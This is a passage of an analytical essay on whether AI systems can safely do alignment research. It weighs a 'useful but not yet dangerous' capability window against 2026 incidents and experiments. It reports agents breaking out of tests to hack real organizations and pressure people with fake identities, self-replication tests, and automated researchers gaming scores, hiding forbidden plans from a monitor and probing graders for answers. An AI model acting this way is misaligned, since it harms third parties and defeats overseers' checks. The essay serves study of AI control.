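Alignment may not have a series of tests like this. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the system. The safer tests are less direct, and some may reward the wrong thing. For example, a system trained to produce research that human judges like may learn to produce research that only looks good. The author thinks the prospects for automated alignment research depend on whether people can find alignment tasks whose results are reasonably safe to observe and reasonably close to what they care about.

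Carlsmith took some comfort from the fact that AI systems also cheat and flatter people when they work on capabilities. Companies have a commercial reason to solve those problems, and the solutions might carry over to alignment research. Another commenter thinks this comfort is misplaced. In the commenter's example, an owner gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the billion and waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for anything improper before pressing the button. If the system is motivated by the reward and can plan far enough ahead, the owner doesn't need to know how to judge its business decisions. Until the system found a way to seize the button, the same method could automate much of the economy without teaching anyone how to evaluate alignment research.

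These arguments seem strong for the final test of alignment, but they are weaker for the everyday work that leads up to it. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for instance, reduced ten kinds of bad behavior that benchmarks could already measure. Capabilities research may also become harder to evaluate as AI improves. Once systems fail only at projects lasting months, each capabilities experiment may become slow and expensive, while some alignment researchers could still learn from experiments that take minutes. Alignment researchers have often had to guess about systems that didn't exist yet, but they should have to guess less once the systems they study are closer to the dangerous ones.

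*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* notes that the speeds of the two kinds of research aren't strictly comparable. People need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI systems reach that level. Restraint could make this possible even if alignment research is always slower than capabilities research.

The argument also weakens the human-first view. A reader of the same note observed that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. Human researchers, like AI researchers, can't safely test their theories on a misaligned superintelligence. If the lack of safe tests is the main obstacle, replacing AI labor with human labor won't remove it, and the argument supports a halt much better than it supports a purely human research program.

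### Does AI help require alignment first?

The ordering argument works against plans that rely on an AI system's good motives before anyone knows how to produce them. Under Carlsmith's plan, people would instead rely at first mainly on limits on what AI systems can do, much as a bank can employ a clerk it doesn't fully trust as long as no clerk can open the vault alone. If early AI helpers only have to be unable to do great harm, nobody has to fully align them first, so the argument doesn't prove that the plan is circular.

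Several other things then have to be true:

1. The limits must hold in practice. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader doubts that any company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field.
2. The systems must still be useful under those limits. An AI that can't run experiments or see the relevant code may be harmless and also of little help.
3. People must be able to recognize good work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that even AI systems with no wish to sabotage anything could produce convincing safety assessments that are catastrophically wrong. Limits on what the helpers can do would give no protection if people then acted on a bad assessment.
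4. The research must produce a reliable way to shape motives before developers build systems that no limits can contain.

Under the fourth condition, Carlsmith's plan has to include the difficult work that Leahy and colleagues say it leaves out. Carlsmith calls the region beyond the window the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people would be relying on them to choose not to. He agrees that developers would need to make enough progress on the systems' motives before entering it. So he and his critics both want important alignment work to come before the most dangerous systems. They disagree about whether limited but untrusted AI systems can do much of that work.

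Carlsmith has another argument against the human-first view. He thinks a safe AI alignment researcher at the level of top human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the AI researcher, and then they would have a large, fast research staff for the rest of the work. This is a good reason for a human-first researcher to aim for the AI researcher before superintelligence.

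But Carlsmith's comparison doesn't defeat the argument that human progress or a halt must come first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned superintelligence requires 100 units of alignment progress and a safe AI researcher requires 95. His comparison would be correct, but people would still have to make nearly all the progress themselves. If the AI researcher requires only 20, his plan looks much better. Carlsmith believes that building a safe AI researcher is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, although he accepts that people can reasonably dispute this. The disagreement is largely about how much progress the AI researcher requires, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

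*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* takes a position between the two sides. It recommends many layers of protection, with a lot of work before and after companies deploy a system, and rejects the idea that safety depends on an AI scientist discovering one brilliant insight. If that's right, it is partly a mistake to ask who must make the breakthrough. But the essay also expects no gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level research and the wide use of powerful AI agents. That would be a problem for any plan that relies on a quiet period in which AI systems finish their safety work.

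### What people would do with a halt

Supporters of AI labor reply that a halt must come with some way to use the extra time. A ten-year delay helps little if researchers are just as confused at the end of it. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith, though unsure, is drawn to saving restraint for the period when AI systems can do useful safety work.

Someone with a human-first view would spend a halt on ordinary science. Yudkowsky has talked about having 100 years and unlimited retries. A halt could provide the years but not retries on a real superintelligence, so researchers would need either theories good enough to work the first time or safe experiments that taught them nearly as much as retries would. MIRI would use the time to produce smarter researchers.

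The argument for halting first is simpler. If building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, then not building it is worthwhile even if the extra time achieves nothing else. In Carlsmith's model, that outcome would still count as a "costly non-failure". Humans could also restart development after a halt, whereas they might be unable to recover from a loss of control. However, the halt would have to last as long as the danger, which would depend on agreements that governments could check and enforce.

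They can also object that the promise of AI help makes a halt less likely. Carlsmith acknowledges several forms of this worry:

- Companies may use the idea of AI safety labor as cover for building dangerous systems.
- People may become complacent and forget how much work they still have to do themselves.
- Safety projects may speed up capabilities or draw attention and money away from restraint.
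- Handing work to AI systems may leave people with a weaker understanding of the world and less control over it, even if the systems behave as intended.

The first worry is especially serious because the excuse would always be available. A company facing calls to stop could say it needed one more generation of AI to finish its alignment research, then say the same about the next one.

Still, a halt on building stronger AI wouldn't have to stop people from using existing systems. Governments could let researchers use them for work on alignment, neuroscience and security during the halt. A supporter of the halt-first view could accept this without believing that the models would solve alignment. The harder disagreement would come when that work slowed and someone proposed building a more capable system to get better help.

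## Is there a capability level that is useful but not yet dangerous?

Carlsmith's plan depends on there being a level of capability at which AI systems can greatly strengthen the three levers but cannot disempower humanity. Nobody has confirmed that such a level exists, and Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether people will get to benefit from one.

His notes define both conditions more precisely. AI systems count as useful if they are capable of the work, assuming that people can elicit it and will pay for the computing power, though he doesn't say how much that would take. They count as not yet dangerous if they have no way of disempowering humanity with a non-trivial chance of success. That could be because people limit what the systems can do, or because the systems don't make and pursue plans at all.

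The term "non-trivial" is imprecise. Someone who would accept a one in a thousand chance of takeover would put the top of the window at a higher capability level than someone who would accept only one in a million.

### How the window could fail

There may be no capability level that is useful but not yet dangerous. By the time AI systems can transform safety work, they might already be able to take over despite people's countermeasures. Carlsmith draws the useful level and the dangerous level at the same point in his diagram of this case, but notes that the dangerous level could come first.

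The useful and dangerous levels could easily be close together, because both require some of the same skills. A system that can find the weak points in a company's monitoring can help fix them or use them to escape. But there is also reason to expect a gap, because people cooperate with a system that is helping them, whereas a system that tries to take over has to overcome people, their security and probably other AI systems.

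Whether AI systems can be very useful before they are dangerous may depend on countermeasures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems become very useful at level 60 but could take over at level 50 without countermeasures. They would then be dangerous before they were very useful. If good security and monitoring raise the dangerous level to 75, systems between 60 and 75 are very useful but can't yet take over. But if the security is worse than everyone believes and the dangerous level is really 58, developers will build systems in that range that they think are safe but that could take over.

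A window could also exist but be too brief to use. Carlsmith says this depends on its width, the normal speed of AI progress, and how much people can slow that progress if they try. Developers could shorten the window further by using the systems inside it to speed up AI research. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on November 30, 2026, similarly warns that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. It adds that progress could also slow.

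People may also fail to get useful work out of systems that could do it. A system that could do excellent safety research but doesn't would look much like one that isn't good enough yet. A developer might respond by building a more capable system, and so move past the useful but not yet dangerous level without having used it.

Finally, developers may not know when they are in the window, a worry that Carlsmith credits to Catherine Brewer. They can test how useful a system is by giving it safety work, but they have to infer how dangerous it is from tests of narrower abilities, because they can't give it a real chance to take over. Those tests can mislead. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behavior.

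People outside the companies know even less. After the Hugging Face hack, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cited a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He said that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents inside their own systems, which can stay hidden. A government trying to slow development at the right moment might therefore have only a small part of the evidence.

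A developer that doesn't realize it has reached the window wastes time in which AI systems could have been helping. Failing to realize that it has left the window is much worse, because the developer may then be giving large amounts of work to systems that can take over.

### How long it might last

A measure of the speed of AI progress helps in estimating how long a window would stay open. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, such as 80 percent. The length of a task is the time it takes a human expert.

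As Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports, METR found that the time horizon for software engineering had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks over roughly the same period. Four months is a convenient round figure for both. The length of the window is then:

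length of window = width in doublings × time per doubling

Suppose the window is three doublings wide, so the systems at the top can complete tasks eight times as long as those at the bottom. The last column of the table shows the case where people take three months to notice they have entered the window.

| Pace of AI progress | Time per doubling | Length of window | Time left after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
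| Current pace | 4 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| A quarter as fast | 16 months | 48 months | 45 months |

Cotra's plan for crunch time needs at least six months to a year. There would be enough time at the current pace, but barely enough at twice the pace, even if people noticed the window at once. Progress might also speed up during the window. If the first doubling took four months, the next took two and the last took one, the window would last seven months.

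Countermeasures and restraint make each other more valuable. If better security widens the window by one doubling, it adds two months when progress is fast, but 16 months when progress has slowed to a quarter of its current pace.

This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured where the window begins or ends. Danger also doesn't necessarily double when task length does. A system might suddenly gain a dangerous ability after several doublings that seemed to change little.

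Even the pace of progress is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, which would make the same window 24 months long. Its estimate three months later would shorten the window to about 14 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either estimate predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

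The existing tests can't settle this, because testers can find a system's time horizon only if some tasks are long enough for it to fail. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reports that the longest task in AISI's set takes a human expert 12 hours. The newest models almost always complete the longest tasks, even though AISI limits how much text they can process on each one. Without that limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. METR has similar trouble measuring the most capable models. The four-month figure is therefore a reasonable summary of how quickly AI systems reached the top of these tests, but weak evidence of how quickly they are improving now.

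### Different windows for different levers

Carlsmith points out that AI systems may become useful for some jobs before others, so each lever may have its own window. The capability level at which a system becomes dangerous may also vary, because different jobs give it different opportunities to do harm. The same model might be safe to use for forecasting but far too dangerous to use for enforcement. A system that forecasts AI progress mostly has to read and write. An automated alignment researcher has to run code and train other models, possibly including its own successors. A system that enforces an agreement might need to be able to hack into a forbidden project and shut it down. AI systems could even be part of the armed forces that enforce a treaty, which Carlsmith calls one of the scariest uses of AI for safety.

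This suggests starting with risk evaluation and negotiation if they turn out to require less capable systems than alignment research does. An agreement that AI systems helped negotiate could slow AI progress and leave more time for alignment research later. However, a company gets little protection from using a model cautiously in one team if another team gives the same model wide access to the company's computers. Whether the company is still in the window depends on everything its AI systems can do, including in their least supervised jobs.

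People can also lower the capability level at which AI systems become useful by working closely with them. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues for AI advisers because people could make up for the advisers' weaknesses. A system that couldn't run a research program alone might still be very useful in a team with people.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks Carlsmith's picture of a frontier and a safety range may not match anything in the real world. In his comments on the essay, he accepts treating capability as a single quantity in a toy model, as long as people remember it is a toy. He is more doubtful about the safety range, because the safety of an AI system depends on much more than its capability.

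A company that did everything right might be able to safely deploy a far more capable system than it can given how well its staff actually work together. Each company or state has its own frontier and range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Wentworth adds that the frontier and the range are not independent, so he doesn't see why it helps to consider them separately. He also asks who is supposed to track the risk, and why decision-makers would listen to them.

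Carlsmith replied that his earlier essay had already mentioned many of these complications, including the number of actors and the many dimensions of capability. He had tried more complicated models and decided they weren't worth the loss of simplicity. He still finds it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that safety has to keep up. He said he would welcome specific proposals for a better model.

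This is a good defense of the model as a way of talking about strategy, but a less convincing one of a plan that requires developers to stop inside the window, because they would have to know where its edges are. AISI acknowledges that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people find quick, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A system could therefore become dangerously good at hacking while still poor at judging alignment research. On a single scale of capability there would seem to be no window, but a developer might be able to create one by training the system less on hacking and more on research.

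A harder problem is that there are multiple developers. If two companies build equally capable systems but only one has good security, the careful company may still be in its window while the other is already past its own, and everyone is exposed to the second company's mistakes. The window may therefore close for everyone when the least careful developer passes the end of its own.

Wentworth also complained that Carlsmith's list of objections was a good guide to what people currently argue about, but not necessarily to how future AI systems would fail. Carlsmith asked him what the list was missing. In 2025 there was little evidence about how such systems would fail, but incidents in 2026 have shown some of the ways capable AI agents go wrong.

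### What AI agents did without permission in 2026

The best-known incident, which CNAS called a "warning shot", is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Indian Express reported that, according to OpenAI's first account, they obtained answers to the test they were taking. They also compromised accounts at other online services. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

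Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects outside the test.

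The agents in AISI's test hadn't escaped, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond the test. But agents behaved the same way in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI warns that a few events under such unusual conditions don't show how likely this behavior is elsewhere.

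Around the same time, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment left them connected. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) compares how the three models behaved once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 did too, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped without being told to, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

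AISI and Anthropic published further results on October 23. Anthropic restarted AISI's most serious run from a point before the attack on the software project, using different models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked no less often. When AISI asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often said yes and then went ahead.

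It isn't clear how this behavior changes as AI systems become more capable. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), AISI found that Mythos 5 reasoned its way toward the conclusion it needed more often than less capable Anthropic models did. Yet of the three models in the earlier incidents, only Anthropic's newer prototype stopped by itself. These are small samples, but they support Wentworth's point that safety depends on more than capability.

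None of these agents came close to disempowering humanity. They were trying to complete a task, and the harm they did or attempted was limited to particular systems and people. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert. Carlsmith's definition of the useful-but-safe window excludes only AI systems with the power to take over, so a plan that fits it can still allow a great deal of serious harm, such as AI systems breaking into a company.

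The incidents do provide evidence about the countermeasures on which the window's upper limit depends. Anthropic's test environment had a basic configuration error. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it admits that it should have reconsidered their internet access sooner as models improved. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. If organizations that specialize in testing AI make these mistakes, estimates of the window should assume ordinary security rather than the best possible security.

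AI systems were already doing useful research by this time, as Chen and colleagues' work on alignment shows, so useful systems have arrived before systems that reliably stay within their instructions. This is a serious problem for any plan that expects the first good AI researchers to be trustworthy. It doesn't refute Carlsmith's plan, which relies on limits at first, but those limits will have to hold against systems that sometimes try to get around them.

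### How close AI systems are to more dangerous abilities

Capability tests give a different kind of evidence, because a system may have a dangerous ability and never misuse it. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that it completed an attack on a corporate network in 6 out of 10 attempts, up from 3 out of 10 for an earlier version. AISI thinks this attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The new version also completed an attack on an industrial control system in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

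These simulated networks had no active defenses. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against actively defended companies, and it is building harder tests that include such defenses.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The rating is OpenAI's own judgment that Astra could do severe damage if someone misused it or it acted without permission, not a finding that it could take over.

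Self-replication is more directly relevant to loss of control. If an AI system can copy itself to other computers and keep running there, people can't stop it just by turning off its developer's machines. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, told models to hack into other computers and copy an AI system onto them. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year.

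The computers in this experiment had weak defenses, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects much less success in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also thinks large models would be easy to catch, because each copy could send around 100 gigabytes through the network.

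Smaller models may avoid part of this second problem. In October, Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as TV boxes and smart ovens (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior) could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) notes that these tests left out some of the security obstacles.

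Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating systems might be possible soon after. These systems would probably spread slowly, doubling in number every few days, but they would be hard to shut down because there would be no central computer to turn off.

Even so, a program that survives on thousands of TV boxes doesn't control much. To disempower humanity, AI systems would also have to gain a great deal of money, computing power or physical force, and keep it while governments and other AI systems tried to stop them. These tests don't measure whether any system could do that, but they do suggest that people shouldn't count on always being able to shut down a rogue system. If people can't, AI becomes dangerous at a lower capability level, even if no model has improved at anything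 else.

The evidence from 2026 therefore fits two situations. AI systems may be early in the window, with useful research skills and no realistic way to take over, or they may still be below it, because their help so far has been too limited to transform safety work. The evidence gives little support for a wide window, since dangerous abilities have been growing quickly alongside useful ones.

### Beyond the window

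In Carlsmith's "spicy zone" beyond the window, safety depends on what AI systems choose to do. A hidden flaw in a system's motives might cause a failed hacking attempt inside the window, but beyond it the same flaw could cause a permanent loss of control.

People can start relying on an AI's motives before they mean to. AISI hadn't told the agents in its test to avoid real targets or to avoid deceiving people because, it explains, it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. This mistake was survivable because the agents had limited power.

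The danger beyond the window comes in degrees. It grows as AI systems have more ways to take over, as each way becomes easier, and as fewer systems have to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk focus too often on the worst case, in which a system could take over very easily in many different ways.

He explains the effect of extra opportunities in terms of a system's inhibitions. A system might refuse one route to power because it involves killing people, but accept another that seems harmless. To use invented numbers, if a system had a 1 percent chance of accepting any given route, it would have about a 39 percent chance of accepting at least one of 50 independent routes. Real choices wouldn't be independent, but the example shows why motives that seem very reliable in a single test may not be reliable enough.

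Similarly, a system that wants power only slightly might not risk a takeover attempt that would probably fail, but it might make one that would almost certainly succeed. A takeover would need many systems to cooperate, which offers some protection because any of them could refuse. But more than half of the agents joined in the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason not to rely on this protection too heavily.

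It would be safer never to enter this region, but Carlsmith expects that limits alone would eventually fail to control superintelligent systems, though he doesn't completely rule out that they could work. People would need monitoring good enough to recognize superhuman strategies, and that would probably require superhuman AI systems that they could trust. Developers will therefore have to either keep making progress on motives as their systems improve or decide not to build superintelligence.

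OpenAI already seems to be moving in this direction. thezvi quotes the company's response to the summer's incidents, which says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Previously, a developer might have looked for most of this evidence just before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test.

AI labor inside the window won't necessarily provide this progress. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay counted his examples of how AI systems already help with alignment and found that nearly all involve limiting or monitoring what AI systems do, and that only one or two might help people understand or shape the systems' motives. More work on limiting and monitoring could widen the window and keep it open longer, but people would still not know how to leave it safely. The work of Chen and colleagues' agents is closer to what's needed, but the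 models they trained had no opportunity to take over.

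## Can people check the safety research that AI produces?

An AI system might do years of safety research in a week, but the research would be little use if nobody could tell which results were right. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to check than others, and that developers should automate those first.

### Empirical and conceptual research

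Carlsmith calls the easiest work to judge "number go up". People choose a score, such as how often a model flatters its users, and check whether it improved. Judging "normal science", such as biology or physics, involves less precise questions, including whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But scientists can test the answers with further experiments, and mathematicians can check proofs, so they have a fairly good record of settling disagreements. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, allows neither kind of check. People can only judge it by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements often persist.

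The category of a piece of work depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question about the distant future may have a true answer, but that doesn't help someone who has to judge a forecast today.

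Much alignment research is what Carlsmith calls empirical, meaning that it is like normal science. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Such experiments run at the speed of computers, and researchers can look inside the models far more easily than neuroscientists can look inside a brain. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as criticizing a plan that nobody can test yet, identifying new threats, or making the overall argument that a system is safe.

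Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical research and use it to make the conceptual research safe to automate. A huge staff of AI experimenters could test and improve the ways in which people check AI work. People can examine the work itself, perhaps with help from other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. They can also examine the process that produced it, as someone who can't follow a string theory textbook might still trust it because of the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith suggests experiments on both:

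- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people catch them.
- Train a model on easy physics problems and see how it does on harder ones that people can still grade. The pattern is evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

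These experiments all use questions whose answers somebody already knows. They can show that a way of checking works in physics, but someone still has to judge whether it will work on an argument that a new AI system is safe. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if they split the job into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it. But he argues that for now people only need to check work at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than checking superhuman research.

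Carlsmith also expects conceptual research to matter less at the beginning. Building a safe superintelligence will probably take a lot of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI alignment researcher mainly by doing much more of the empirical work they already do. The exception is deciding whether that AI researcher is safe, which is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many different experimental results into one estimate of risk. He hopes that people can do this without much AI help.

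### Research with a score to raise

Chen and colleagues built automated alignment researchers that did "number go up" research, which aims to improve a measured score. They chose this kind of research partly because it is fairly safe to automate when judging whether a fix worked doesn't depend on a person's opinion. The ten failures to be fixed were deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document).

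For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper about its method. Monitoring models compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. On each benchmark, a method's result was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

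share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 percent on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve, so a method couldn't score well by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

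Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark for each failure from the agents. For prompt injection, the agents worked with tests that placed the injected instructions in ordinary text, while the withheld benchmark tested a model using software tools. The leading method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, their methods didn't carry over to new tests. The success therefore depended partly on people choosing a varied set of benchmarks for the agents.

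The comparison with humans was more limited. The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues paid them $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

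Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score and couldn't revise them, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of it was luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that were typically off by 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. The results on the hidden benchmarks show that the improvement wasn't just luck, but they don't show how large the agents' lead over people would be in a fair contest.

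The results also show that a method can pass a test despite a sizeable drop in the model's score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the target model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The ten best methods all passed, but the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the test had too few questions to distinguish a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points from chance. Chen and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but someone who saw only the word "passed" could easily believe that the methods had not made the models any worse.

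In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the early version's score on an AI-run audit to 65 percent. The finished Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Anthropic adds that such audits are only proxies for real misbehavior, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

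### How the agents cheated

A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 methods that the agents tried and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved its code. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. Only one cheating method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

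The 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

An earlier experiment shows how inventive agents can be when they are judged only by a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on methods for training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that the weak model stands in for people and the strong one for AI much smarter than people. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

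Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, although a second method failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' other leading ideas in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of the larger model's ability, but they also think the agents tend to find tricks that suit a particular model and dataset.

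The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, and they used this to extract the answers. An agent would change its answer to only one test question, and if the score went up, the new answer was right. On the programming problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, so they needed no help from the weak model. Wen and colleagues had not expected any of this. They added protections, but the agents found new ways around them.

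People built the tests for this work, removed shortcuts from the data and worked out that some high scores were fake. They did much more than propose research directions, which Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called their only meaningful role in Import AI (2026). Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat.

For now, Wen and colleagues spend far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would spend inventing them. This supports Leike's view that checking is often easier. But Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce methods that work for reasons nobody can follow. The researchers suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

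### Research without a score

Most research has no single number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on this kind of work. The agent was given the main question from each of a set of newly finished papers, which weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

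One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it started with. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credit for computing power. David Africa of AISI gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other paper 1, a strong rejection.

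The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and carried out literature reviews that impressed the reviewers. Their first ideas resembled the ones the human researchers had started with, but the agents failed when those ideas ran into problems. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because six failed attempts don't show that such a detector is impossible.

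AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems. The agents' own review system accepted none of the drafts, but it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, never by starting again with a better design. This kept the papers honest but made them harder to judge. Africa complained that the persona paper was so hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done and found.

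Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their design and conclusions. The team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. But they couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to test newer systems, so the result may not stay true for long.

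The experiment is mildly encouraging about whether people can check AI safety research. Both papers were empirical, and experts easily recognized that they were bad, as we would expect from Carlsmith's account of normal science. But very few AI papers will have a reviewer who has already spent months on the same question, and the AI reviewers can't yet take that person's place. They were right to reject these papers, but this doesn't show that they can tell good papers from bad ones, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

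Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better score. They did find five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five. Agents can evidently make serious errors without any hidden plan, so someone has to check for them.

### How research without sabotage could reach a false conclusion

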